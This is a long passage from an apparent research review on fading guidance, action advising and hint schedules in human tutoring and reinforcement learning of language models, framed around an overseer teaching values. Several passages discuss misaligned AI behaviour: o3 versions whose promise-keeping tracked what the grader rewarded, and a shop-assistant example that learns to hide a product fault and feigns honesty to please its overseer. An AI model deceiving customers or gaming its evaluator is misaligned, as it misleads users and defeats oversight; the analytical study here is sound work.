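The adaptive group learned more in less time and from fewer worked steps. On familiar problems, only students with lower grades benefited, scoring 95 with adaptive fading and 77 with the timetable. Students with higher grades scored about 95 either way. Adaptive fading also let students start solving steps one problem earlier, which may account for part of the difference. Even the adaptive group mostly failed on problems with a different structure.

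Reisslein and colleagues tested their students right after the lesson. *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, by Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, provides evidence on lasting effects from a series of studies with a computer tutor for geometry. The tutor prompted students to give a reason for each step, and the adaptive version withdrew help based on their reasons as well as their answers.

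In a laboratory study with 57 German students, adaptive fading led to better transfer than fixed fading and ordinary problem solving with the tutor's hints, taken together. The method accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on the immediate test and 8% on the delayed one, so the benefit lasted. In American classrooms, adaptive fading beat ordinary problem solving by 0.96 standard deviations on a delayed test, but that comparison involved only about two dozen students.

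Several other studies in the series found no difference in learning between faded examples and ordinary problem solving, although in one of them the examples saved time. This may be because the tutor already gave feedback and hints on every problem. Many earlier experiments compared worked examples with problems students solved without help, which makes examples look better. For an overseer, this suggests that fading matters less when the learner can already get a correction at each step.

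The best pace for withdrawing help also depends on the learner. Kalyuga cites a study of engineering students that withdrew one step of help either every problem or every two problems. Students with little prior knowledge did 1.30 standard deviations better at the slower pace, while those with more knowledge did 0.47 standard deviations worse.

Adaptive fading requires the tutor to recognise success, which is harder in conversation than in a circuit problem. Hou, Lee and colleagues gave 131 adults three Python tasks, each with a different AI tutor. One tutor answered every request, one only asked questions, and one gave more help when the learner was stuck and less when the learner made progress. Learners found the adaptive tutor less frustrating than the one that only asked questions, although it required as much thought. But they often did not answer its questions, so the adaptive tutor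 had to judge their progress from other messages. It could safely reduce its help when a message addressed the decision that the learner was stuck on.

### Struggling before the lesson

Researchers who study productive failure recommend withholding help at the start, which seems to contradict the evidence on novices. In the learning scientist Manu Kapur's method, students first try to solve a problem they haven't been taught to solve. For example, they might invent a way to measure how consistently a footballer scores before they have heard of the standard deviation. Most fail to find the standard solution. The teacher then compares their attempts with the standard solution and explains why it works.

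Kapur found that students taught this way understood the concept better than students who received the explanation first, and did about as well on the calculations. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur also found that problem solving before instruction worked better on average, especially in studies that followed Kapur's design closely.

Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012), in *Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, argue instead for fully guided instruction. On the cognitive-load view, a novice who searches for an unknown method wastes working memory that an explanation would have freed. Later experiments by Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller support this view for complex material. Primary-school pupils learning about energy efficiency did better when the explanation came before the problems, and the advantage extended to new kinds of problem when the material had many interacting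 parts.

The two sides disagree more about when to give guidance than about how much to give. Students in Kapur's lessons eventually receive a full explanation, and Hou, Lee and colleagues note that early struggle helps only if such an explanation follows. Productive failure is therefore poor evidence for teaching with outcome rewards alone, and better evidence for letting a learner make an attempt before the teacher comments on it.

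Whether to explain first probably depends on whether students know enough to make a meaningful attempt. For example, students who understand averages can invent several plausible measures of consistency, but students who have never seen a circuit can only guess at its resistance. Koedinger similarly concludes that more assistance helps when it reduces excessive cognitive load, and less helps when the difficulty makes students build their own knowledge.

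### Mild and severe threats

The closest human experiments on values varied how much pressure people were under rather than how much explanation they got. In 1965, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman showed boys an attractive toy robot and told them not to play with it. He threatened some with his anger and unspecified consequences, and told others only that playing with it was wrong. Almost all the boys obeyed while they were alone with the robot.

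Several weeks later, a different adult left the boys with the same toys and did not mention the rule. Most of the boys who had received the severe threat now played with the robot, while most of those who had received the mild threat did not. Severity made no such difference for boys who had Freedman in the room during their first session, so the effect apparently depended on the boys resisting the temptation by themselves.

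The usual explanation is that people look for reasons for their own behaviour. A boy who obeys a severe threat can tell himself that he was afraid of being punished, but a boy who obeys a mild one can't easily explain it that way. He is therefore more likely to conclude that he doesn't want to play with the robot or that it would be wrong.

This is an example of underspecification. Under a severe threat, a child's obedience could come from respect for the rule or fear of punishment, and the second session distinguishes the two by removing the threat. The same logic applies to the versions of o3 whose promise-keeping changed with what they believed the grader would reward.

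Mark Lepper extended the finding to a new situation in 1973. Children who had obeyed a mild threat about a toy cheated less in an unrelated game some weeks later than children who had obeyed a severe one. This is evidence that people generalize values, in this case to honesty.

The psychological explanation, cognitive dissonance, is less secure than it once seemed. The theory holds that people change their attitudes to fit actions they cannot otherwise justify. In 2024, a large group of laboratories repeated a classic test of it, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse did not change their opinion more than those who felt obliged to write the essay. This result makes it risky to base a training method on cognitive dissonance, though it does not refute the toy experiments, which used children and a different procedure.

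### Which explanations carry over to models

When a result in students is explained by the limits of human working memory, that explanation gives little reason to expect the same result in a language model. A redundant explanation takes up a student's attention, but in supervised fine-tuning, repeating a step the learner already predicts wastes computation and hardly changes the model.

Dense guidance can still harm a capable model that already has a working method, because a teacher that prefers another method will push the model away from its own. Kalyuga describes a similar conflict in human experts, who have to reconcile a well-tested way of thinking with the one in the lesson. Armandpour and colleagues found that scores on successful attempts were nearly useless, which also supports correcting failures more than successes, whatever the size of the learner's memory.

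Novices and weak models need help for different reasons. A human novice may run out of working memory while searching for a solution, whereas a model that learns from pass/fail scores gets no information if every attempt fails. In both cases, a demonstration or partial solution can help the learner get started. Salden and colleagues suggested that examples simply deliver information faster. This applies directly to models, since a demonstration carries far more bits than a score.

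The analogy between human learners and models is strongest for lack of practice. Let $x$ be a problem and $h$ a hint. A learner that always trains with the hint improves $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$, its probability of giving a good answer $y$ when it has the hint. The test measures $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability without the hint. Raising the first can raise the second, but is not guaranteed to. People and models therefore both need practice under test conditions, and developers have begun to automate the gradual removal of hints for language models.

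Other human results transfer poorly. Kalyuga's examples include students who lost interest in writing journals when prompts became unnecessary, which has no obvious counterpart in a training run. Productive failure depends on students remembering their failed attempts when they receive the explanation. A model trained on pass/fail scores retains nothing from a run of failures unless the teacher's feedback refers to the attempts. Self-distillation with feedback does this, and it matches Kapur's lessons more closely than a period of unaided reinforcement learning would.

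Model size is also a poor measure of expertise. The reversal effect predicts that novices need the most guidance, yet in one experiment a small student did better with fewer supervised tokens. A small model can be practised at a narrow task that is new to a large one. An overseer that adapts its guidance should therefore measure the learner's success on the task itself.

The toy experiments with children have no direct equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the update has no step that infers why the learner obeyed. Standard GRPO even rescales the scores within each group of answers, so penalties of 1 and 100 have the same effect if nothing else varies. A language model might still acquire a motive from the reasons it writes while deciding what to do. Experiments on models are needed to test whether weaker pressure then produces a firmer value, because the results with children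 cannot settle it.

Adaptive fading has a further problem when the lesson is a value. A correct step in a circuit problem is good evidence that the student can solve the problem. In the shop, an overseer that withdrew guidance after a run of honest answers would withdraw it just as soon from an assistant that only wanted to please the overseer. To fade guidance safely, the overseer would have to judge the assistant on cases where honesty conflicts with the expected reward. Checking reasons as well as answers, as the geometry tutor did, would help only if the assistant's stated reasons were its real ones.

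## Spending a limited budget of advice

An overseer that can step in only a few times has to choose which of the learner's thousands of decisions most need help. Fading doesn't settle this, because it determines only when help ends. Researchers have studied this choice for more than a decade as action advising, in which a teacher with a fixed budget of advice tells a reinforcement learner which action to take in chosen states. Their experiments use games, puzzles and web tasks, so all of the results concern skill.

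### A teacher with a fixed number of tips

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the problem its standard form. A teacher has learned a fixed policy $\pi$ for a task that a learner is starting from scratch. The teacher sees every state $s$ the learner reaches, and in $n$ of those states it may tell the learner to take the action $\pi(s)$. It cannot inspect or change the learner's internals. The two must share a set of actions, but they can use different learning algorithms and represent the game differently. Torrey and Taylor hoped that such teachers would one day train human players, who would lose patience with comments on every move.

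The learner keeps a table or formula of Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the total reward it will earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but one time in twenty it explores by picking at random. After each step, it corrects the estimate using the reward $r$ it received and the state $s'$ it reached. In Q-learning, the simplest version of this method, the correction is

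$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards.

When a teacher advises an action, the learner takes it and updates its estimate as usual. Advice therefore has the same effect as lucky exploration. The update doesn't record that a teacher suggested the action, so the learner will repeat it only if it leads to good rewards. The starting estimates therefore matter too. A learner that starts by assuming every untried action is excellent will try all the others before it repeats an advised one. Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic starting values, which let their learners benefit much more from advice.

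### Which states deserve a tip

In some states any action will do, and in others a wrong move loses the game. Torrey and Taylor measure the importance of a state as the difference between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the teacher has these Q-values in two states of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects food in a maze and avoids four ghosts.

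| State | Left | Up | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 1,205 | 1,202 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Junction next to a ghost | 1,400 | 1,250 | 1,050 | 350 |

Early advising, the simplest method, gives advice in every state until the budget runs out, so it uses up a piece of advice in the corridor as well as at the junction. Importance advising gives advice only in states whose importance reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 200, it gives no advice in the corridor and advises "left" at the junction.

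Mistake correcting also requires the learner to announce its intended action. The teacher then gives advice only if the state is important enough and the announced action differs from the one the teacher would take. If the learner already plans to go left at the junction, no advice is used up. In predictive advising, the learner doesn't announce its action. Instead, the teacher predicts it with a classifier, which it trains after each game on the learner's latest moves.

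All three methods with a threshold apply it to the loss from the worst move in a state, not to the size of the learner's mistake. A learner about to go up at the junction would lose only 150 points, but the teacher corrects it because the worst move there would lose 350. In a state where the worst move loses 150, the teacher gives no advice even if the learner is about to make that move.

### A thousand tips in Pac-Man

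Torrey and Taylor gave their Pac-Man teachers a budget of 1,000 tips, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, to use across 1,000 training games. They trained two kinds of learner. One described the game with 16 simple features and could reach about 2,600 points per game. The other used 7 carefully engineered features and could reach about 3,800. Random play earns about 250.

The comparison used the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a learner improves sooner. Mistake correcting generally did best, and predictive advising matched it for 16-feature learners with teachers of the same kind. Early advice helped those learners a lot but did not significantly help 7-feature learners.

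The best timing also varied with the learner and the advising method. The best teachers of 16-feature learners gave most of their advice within the first 10 games. When teacher and learner both used 7 features, the best teachers spread their advice over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) repeated the comparison and reported average scores over all 1,000 training games. Every teacher chose its advice from the same policy, so the teachers differed only in when they gave it.

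| Method | Score of 16-feature learner | Budget lasted | Score of 7-feature learner | Budget lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | – | 3,080 | – |
| Early advising | 1,910 | 2 games | 3,113 | 2 games |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 10 games | 3,162 | 30 games |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 20 games | 3,430 | 240 games |

Early advising produced about 70% of the gain from mistake correcting for the 16-feature learner, but about 10% for the 7-feature learner. This is probably because the 16-feature learner has a simpler policy to learn and soon reaches its limit, so almost any early help is useful. The 7-feature learner has more to learn and still makes serious mistakes long after early advising has used up the budget.

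These results are biased toward the methods with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one for each pair. Importance advising with a threshold of zero is the same as early advising, so a tuned version could hardly do worse than early advising. An overseer that trains a new model only once cannot tune the threshold this way.

The advantage also depends on the task. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, no single move decides the outcome. With 100 tips, mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have only small advantages. The classifier correctly predicted only about half of the learner's moves, and predictive advising no longer stood out.

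A teacher can also learn when to advise. In Q-Teaching, a method by Fachantidis and colleagues, the teacher practises on learners and gets a reward for each tip but none for staying silent. The reward is the Q-value of the advised action minus the Q-value of either the learner's intended action or the worst action. The best version of Q-Teaching raised the 7-feature learner to 3,235 points, less than tuned mistake correcting achieved.

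An older method, by Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues, scored 2,145 with the 16-feature learner, beating mistake correcting. But its teacher had to watch 1,000 games in each of 500 practice sessions, or half a million games, to learn when to give advice. That much training only makes sense for an overseer that will teach many similar learners.

### The cost of watching

A teacher that waits for important mistakes has to watch every move until its advice budget runs out. People cannot pay attention for that long, and an AI overseer uses computation on every state it reads. Amir, Kamar and colleagues therefore measured how often the teacher had to look as well as how fast the learner improved in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016).

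One experiment compared methods in which the teacher decides when to advise with methods in which the learner asks. The learners used the 7-feature description of Pac-Man and had already practised alone for 100 games. After 200 games with a teacher, learners whose mistakes were corrected in important states averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. The other methods did not differ significantly from one another, although two of them also left the decision to the teacher. The advantage therefore came from the teacher's knowledge of which mistakes matter, not simply from letting the teacher decide when to advise.

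To use this knowledge, the teacher had to assess 72,382 states, compared with at most 6,359 in the methods where the learner asked for advice.

Amir and colleagues then divided the work between learner and teacher. The learner requested attention when its own Q-values suggested that a state was important, and the teacher decided whether to give a tip. The learner improved about as fast as it did with constant watching, while the teacher assessed 11% fewer states (64,711). However, the budget took longer to run out, so the teacher had to remain available for 140 games. The reduction in states assessed was much larger for learners that had practised alone for 300 games, because they were better at recognising important states.

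Asking for advice when uncertain worked poorly in this arrangement. The learner asked when its Q-values for the available actions were close together. They may be close because the state is confusing, but often they are close because the choice hardly matters, and then the teacher gave no advice. Asking at random worked better. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful as reasons to ask in tasks where a learner can undo its mistakes, such as mapping new terrain.

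### Good players and good teachers

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) derives bounds on how much reward an advised learner loses while it learns. The bounds support the intuition that advice from good teachers helps the learner and advice from bad ones hurts it, but a teacher's own score doesn't reliably predict the quality of its advice.

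Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man players, let each play 500 games alone, and then had each advise five kinds of learner. Each teacher gave one tip every four moves until it had given 1,000. The most helpful teacher had scored 2,608 points on its own, compared with 3,634 for the best player. The second most helpful was almost as good a teacher and improved all five kinds of learner, though it had the lowest score of the six, 2,493.

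The reason is that the teacher's Q-value for an action assumes that the teacher will also make all the later moves. A strong player may rate a narrow passage between two ghosts highly because it knows how to get out. A learner that gets one tip and then plays on alone may enter the passage and die there. Sparse advice therefore has to be good even when a novice makes the next moves.

The two most helpful teachers also had the most consistent scores, relative to their averages. Fachantidis and colleagues tested this pattern with 30 more teachers that differed only in their training experience. Teachers that played less consistently tended to teach worse, but the correlation was only −0.3. A teacher's own average score correlated with its learner's at +0.3, just short of statistical significance. Neither measure is a good substitute for testing a teacher on real learners.

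An overseer can have the same problem with a language model. In the shop, the overseer might open an answer with "Yes, the lid leaks", intending to offer a replacement next. If the learner has to finish the answer and doesn't know about replacements, the customer will be told truthfully that the lid leaks but won't be offered a new one.

### Unfamiliar states and second-hand advice

Deep reinforcement learning represents Q-values with a neural network, and a learner in a complex game may never see exactly the same state twice. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to decide when the learner should ask for advice. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020), the learner asks mainly in states unlike those in which it has already received advice.

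To measure how much a state differs from those where it has already received advice, the learner trains one network to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network. It trains only on states where it received advice, so a large prediction error means that the current state is unlike them. The larger the error, the more likely the learner is to ask for advice.

Tracking the novelty of advice helped when the teacher arrived late. In a small grid maze, the teacher became available only after 25,000 of 100,000 steps. By then, learners that requested advice when they were uncertain or in an unfamiliar state had already settled on a poor policy, and they failed to learn from the teacher. The learner that tracked novelty of advice still requested it and improved.

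In the maze, a budget could also be too large. Early advising worked reasonably well with 5,000 tips, but performance collapsed with 50,000, even though the teacher always knew the shortest path. The learner had followed instructions for the first half of its training and had too little experience making its own decisions. Novelty of advice avoided this because the learner did not use its whole budget.

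Results in five simplified Atari games were less clear. At the end of training, learners that used novelty of advice scored on average 20% higher than learners that used early advising with a budget of 50,000, and 17% higher with a budget of 250,000. Learners that asked at random scored 6% and 16% higher than those that used early advising. With the larger budget, spacing out advice was almost as good as choosing it by novelty.

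A learner can also stretch its budget by reusing advice. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana trained a separate network to imitate the teacher's tips. In some of its games, the learner then followed this network's suggestions whenever the network recognised the state. The table shows three of the five Atari games they tested, with 25,000 tips over 5 million steps.

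| Game | No advice | Early advising | Advice with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| Q*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 3,814 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 8,614 |

In Q*bert, early advice alone was worse than none, but reusing it more than made up for the loss. The learner followed reused advice in about 15% of its steps, so 25,000 pieces of advice guided roughly 750,000 actions. About 93% of those actions matched what the teacher would have done. Each result averages only three runs, and the differences in the other two games were small. Reuse also means that the learner follows a network that imitates the teacher, so any pattern the network copies wrongly will reach the learner many times.

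### Language models as advisers

The advisers in the experiments so far had mastered the learner's exact task. An overseer is more likely to be a general language model that gives plausible but sometimes wrong advice, and each request takes time and costs money. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies when a learner should request such advice.

Their learner estimates the value of a reply before it asks. It predicts the probability $\hat p(y)$ of each possible reply $y$ and the return $\hat V(y)$ it would expect after receiving that reply. It then compares the average with $\hat V_0$, the return it expects without asking. In simplified form, the rule is to ask if

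$$\sum_y \hat p(y)\,\hat V(y) - \hat V_0 - \beta \ge c$$

where $\beta$ is a margin for errors in the estimate and $c$ is the price of a request.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the reply will raise the expected return from 0.10 to 0.14, and a 30% chance that it will change nothing. The average gain is 0.028. The learner subtracts a margin of 0.010, which leaves 0.018, and doesn't ask because this is less than the 0.020 needed to justify a request. When it does ask, it checks the suggested action against its own estimates before taking it, so it may use up a request and then ignore the advice.

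Shihab and colleagues tested the rule in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows simple written instructions. One task was to reach the only object in a room, and the other was to reach the right object among several. The table gives the results with a 7-billion-parameter adviser, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes. A 1.5-billion-parameter adviser gave nearly the same results.

| When the learner asks | Return, one object | Requests | Return, several objects | Requests |
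|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.057 | 3,403 | 0.061 | 3,391 |
| When uncertain | 0.086 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the expected gain exceeds the price | 0.123 | 82 | 0.117 | 65 |

In both tasks, asking for advice at every step was worse than never asking. The selective rule gave a small gain in one task, with about 80 requests instead of 3,400. It did not help in the other task, where the learner still made 65 requests and did not detect that they were useless.

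Choosing when to ask did not produce the gain. When Shihab and colleagues gave other learners the same number of requests, the selective rule never reliably beat a schedule that used them all early, and it beat random timing in only one of four comparisons. In a longer run of 500 episodes, its advantage over never asking shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A developer could apparently have gotten most of the benefit by asking a few dozen questions at the start.

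This seems to contradict the Pac-Man results, where careful timing mattered a great deal for the 7-feature learner. One difference is that the Pac-Man teachers had accurate Q-values and could identify serious mistakes, while the BabyAI learner had to judge the value of advice from its own rough estimates.

Another reason constant asking did poorly is that the advisers were small models whose bad suggestions overrode a learner that was improving. The result therefore does not show that frequent advice from a strong overseer would do harm. The maze experiment is better evidence against too much advice because its teacher was perfect.

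### Fewer, longer interventions

A language model's actions are tokens, so a single action is a tiny intervention. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a teacher write whole passages. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner starts solving a logic puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter teacher takes over for a while, and the learner finishes. The learner trains on whether the answer is correct and also learns to match the teacher's probabilities in the passage the teacher wrote.

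Yang and colleagues gave the teacher about 8,000 tokens per puzzle and varied how many passages it split them into. In Survo, a number-grid puzzle, the learner solved 50.7% of test puzzles after training with two passages of about 4,000 tokens each, 43.5% with four of 2,000, and 33.5% with eight of 1,000. The three splits ranked the same way on two other puzzles.

Short passages may end before the teacher has finished its argument, which leaves the learner in the same position as a Pac-Man novice in a narrow corridor. Another possible cause is a lack of attempts without help. The learner normally made eight attempts per puzzle, two of them with help. If the total stayed at eight, the version with eight short passages left no unaided attempts.

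Timing within an attempt mattered too. Help after the learner's first 512 tokens worked better than help at the start in all three puzzles, and raised the success rate in Minesweeper from 14.8% to 19.3%. Performance fell substantially when the teacher wrote the opening instead of the learner. The benefit therefore came from building on the learner's own attempt, as in DAgger. Waiting for 2,048 tokens lowered the Minesweeper success rate to 12.5%, perhaps because too little room remained to correct early errors.

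An overseer can also save its budget for problems it can solve. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks on websites, with the larger model GPT-4o as its teacher. GPT-4o failed about a third of the tasks in one set and half in the other, so many requests for a demonstration produced nothing useful.

After each failure by the learner, their program looks up similar past failures and estimates the teacher's chance of success as

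$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the teacher solved past task $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. If three past tasks have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and the teacher solved only the most similar one, the estimate is $0.9/2.0 = 0.45$. The program asks the teacher if the estimate reaches a threshold of about 0.3, or if it has too little evidence to judge.

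Together with a rule that trained the learner on only the most informative steps, this cut requests to the teacher by 22.6% on average, which saves money. Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable, but they were slightly lower in three of four comparisons. In one, the learner solved 46 of 150 tasks, down from 50.

### Speed of learning and the learner's values

All these researchers started with a known reward, such as game points or a correct answer. Fachantidis and colleagues explicitly assume that the teacher and the learner have the same reward and goal. Torrey and Taylor expected advice to change how soon a learner reached its final level of play, but not the level itself. Experiments like these can show that a learner reached a known goal faster, but not that it adopted a value from its teacher, because the reward already pointed to the same goal.

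Suppose the teacher's value and the reward disagree. The shop scores each conversation by customer satisfaction, and hiding the kettle's leak earns 0.8 while admitting it earns 0.3. If the overseer uses its whole advice budget to tell the assistant to admit the leak, the update rule moves the assistant's estimate for admitting it up towards 0.3, but no higher.

Now the assistant explores and hides the leak five times. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, this raises its estimate for hiding to $0.8 \times (1 - 0.9^5) \approx 0.33$. From then on it hides the leak. The advice only delayed this, because the assistant treated honesty as one more action to try and found that it earned little reward.

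Training directly on the teacher's words could have a more lasting effect, because it makes those words more likely regardless of the reward. Yang and colleagues do this, although they reduce its strength to zero over the course of training. They measured only whether the model solved problems, so their results don't show whether a value learned this way would last.

Advice could still matter for values if the reward favours the right behaviour but the learner never tries it. Amir and colleagues trained some Pac-Man players in a maze without the power pellets that let them eat ghosts. When the pellets returned, these players did not learn to use them on their own, but improved quickly with advice. Similarly, an assistant that never admits a fault cannot discover that honesty wins customers back.

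The rules for choosing when to advise would also need to change. If an overseer computed importance from customer satisfaction, a small lie that no customer notices would have an importance near zero. Mistake correcting would give no advice to an assistant that is honest only to please people. As with fading, the overseer would have to look for cases where honesty and satisfaction conflict, even if little is at stake. The budget for such cases might be small, since 164 demonstrations were enough to reverse the ship dispatchers' choices, but none of the experiments on advising tested such a rule.

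Letting the learner decide when to ask for advice would be riskier when it is learning values than when it is learning skills. A Pac-Man player that misjudges a state soon loses points and can correct its estimate. An assistant whose only goal is satisfaction would consider a harmless-looking lie unimportant, so it would not ask for advice before telling one.

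## Giving hints during reinforcement learning and taking them away

When a language model learns from outcome rewards, an overseer can tell from its attempts when it needs help. If the model fails a problem eight times in a row, the overseer can add a hint to the prompt, then remove it once the model succeeds. Researchers have built several schedules of this kind since 2025. Their experiments measure skill in mathematics, simulated household chores, web searches and programming.

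### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's score $R_i$ with the average score $\bar R$ of a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each of the two gets $+1.73$ and each of the other six gets $-0.58$. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the learner doesn't change. The same happens if all eight pass.

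Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. All attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, so the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
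| 0.99 | 0.08 |

A developer could also get mixed groups by letting the learner try more often, but this takes much more compute. At a success rate of 10%, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing a mixed group. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 84 attempts to reach the same chance.

Weak models waste many problems this way. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, trained three models on the same 15,000 mathematics problems. With plain GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model never produced a correct answer to 40% of the problems during training, compared with 1.3% for the strongest of the three models.

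### A reason to help and a reason to stop

Suppose a hint raises the chance of success on a problem from 1% to 50%. The chance of a mixed group then rises from 8% to 99%. After some training, the learner succeeds 50% of the time without the hint and 99% of the time with it. Now the hint lowers the chance of a mixed group from 99% to 8%, so the overseer should remove it.

This resembles the expertise reversal effect in human learners, but it comes from comparing attempts within a group, not from working memory. It would hold even if the developer didn't care how the learner performs without hints.

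Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, extend the argument to whole classes of similar tasks. Let $s_C$ be the average success rate in a class without help and $\sigma_C$ the rate with help. If the help raises every task's success rate by the same amount, it increases the expected variance of scores within a group only when

$$s_C < \sigma_C < 1 - s_C$$

A class with a success rate of 20% benefits from help that raises the rate to anything below 80%. Once the unaided rate reaches 50%, any further help reduces the signal.

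These calculations describe how much the learner can learn while the hint is in the prompt, but not whether it will also do better without the hint. Based on them alone, giving a useful hint every time would look best, but that turned out badly when Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried it.

### Two forerunners

Researchers used temporary teachers in reinforcement learning before they applied it to language models. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a term to the training objective that pulls the learner's action probabilities towards a teacher's in the states the learner reaches. The weight of this term can change during training, because the aim is for the learner to maximise its own reward rather than copy the teacher.

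In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a guide policy starts each attempt and the learner finishes it. The learner first masters the last stretch before the goal, then takes over earlier and earlier. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that shortens the guide's part in stages, based on a moving average of measured performance. Faded worked examples have the same structure, often removing the last step of a solution first.

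### Schedules that people designed

The simplest schedule for language models is a fixed switch. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added the first part of a reference solution to hard mathematics problems. In one problem, the learner must find the possible values of $f(1000)$ for an unknown function $f$. The hint shows that applying $f$ twice always returns the original number, and the learner has to work out the rest.

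A learner with 1.5 billion parameters received half of each solution as a hint for 100 training steps and a quarter for the next 1,900. Its average on five mathematics tests, taken without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. A learner that received half of each solution throughout reached 60.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues list 60.4% for the same starting model after 2,000 steps without hints, so giving half of each solution throughout may have been no better than giving no hints. Adding a final stage without hints brought no significant improvement.

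*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) withdraws help in stages. The learner does chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, with files of written skills in its prompt. The maximum number of files falls from six to three and then to zero. Every ten training steps, the program tests the learner with and without each file, discards the files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. A 3-billion-parameter learner trained this way completed 87.9% of tasks without any files, compared with 78.2% for a similar learner that had never had them.

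*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives hints in three tiers. It gives none for the first 15% of training, because some problems look too hard only until the learner has picked up the answer format. After that, if all attempts at a problem fail, the learner gets a hint naming the relevant concept. If it still fails, it gets an outline of a plan, and if that fails too, a concrete calculation step. The first successful attempt replaces one of the failed attempts in the group.

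This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 45.2% to 50.9%. Offering hints from the start gave an average of only about 46%, and skipping the two abstract tiers gave 48.4%.

Liao and colleagues have the learner write its own hints. During training, it condenses the reference solution into a plan at one of three levels of detail. In the main version, SAGE, the learner first tries each problem without a hint, and the program raises the level only until an attempt succeeds, so hints disappear as the learner improves. A version that uses less compute raises the level by one whenever the success rate on the previous pass through the data was below 35%, and never lowers it.

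SAGE beat plain GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points on average for the three models, but took 2.3 times as long to train in the case that Liao and colleagues timed. The faster version of SAGE took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained 0.2 to 1.1 points.

Liao and colleagues also repeated the Scaf-GRPO method on their own problems, and it did slightly worse than plain GRPO for all three models. They suspect that the hints, which came from a different model than in the original study, gave too much away. Because the method depends so much on its hints, a person or an automated system needs to check them.

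### A teacher model that decides

AutoScaffold, from November 2026, leaves these decisions to a teacher model, GPT-5.5, whose own parameters stay fixed. The learner starts without any written strategies. After every ten training steps, the teacher goes through the following loop:

1. It inspects the learner's attempts. It can request statistics, single attempts or all attempts at one task, up to 15 times, and reread its last three decisions. At step 30 of one ALFWorld run, the learner completed only 6.2% of heating tasks without help. In four failed attempts, it went to or used the coffee machine or the stove 38 times and never tried the microwave, the only appliance that heats things.
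2. It diagnoses what goes wrong in each class of tasks. Here it decided that heating needed instructions of its own.
3. It writes a scaffold. This is usually a general strategy for the class. In mathematics, the teacher also sets how much of the reference solution to reveal for each problem.
4. It validates new strategies. The current learner attempts a reserved set of tasks with the new text, with the old text and with neither. The teacher then adopts the new text, keeps the old one, combines them or removes both.
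5. It adjusts how often the learner gets the strategy, up to a maximum of half the groups. In another run, the learner was already good at cleaning tasks by step 40, so the teacher kept the text but used it less often.

When training ends, the researchers remove all scaffolds and test the learner alone. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter learner completed 93.9% of tasks, 7.2 points more than with plain reinforcement learning. The two averages weight the six types of chore differently, and equal weights would make the gain about 9.4 points. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter learner improved from 42.1% to 46.1%.

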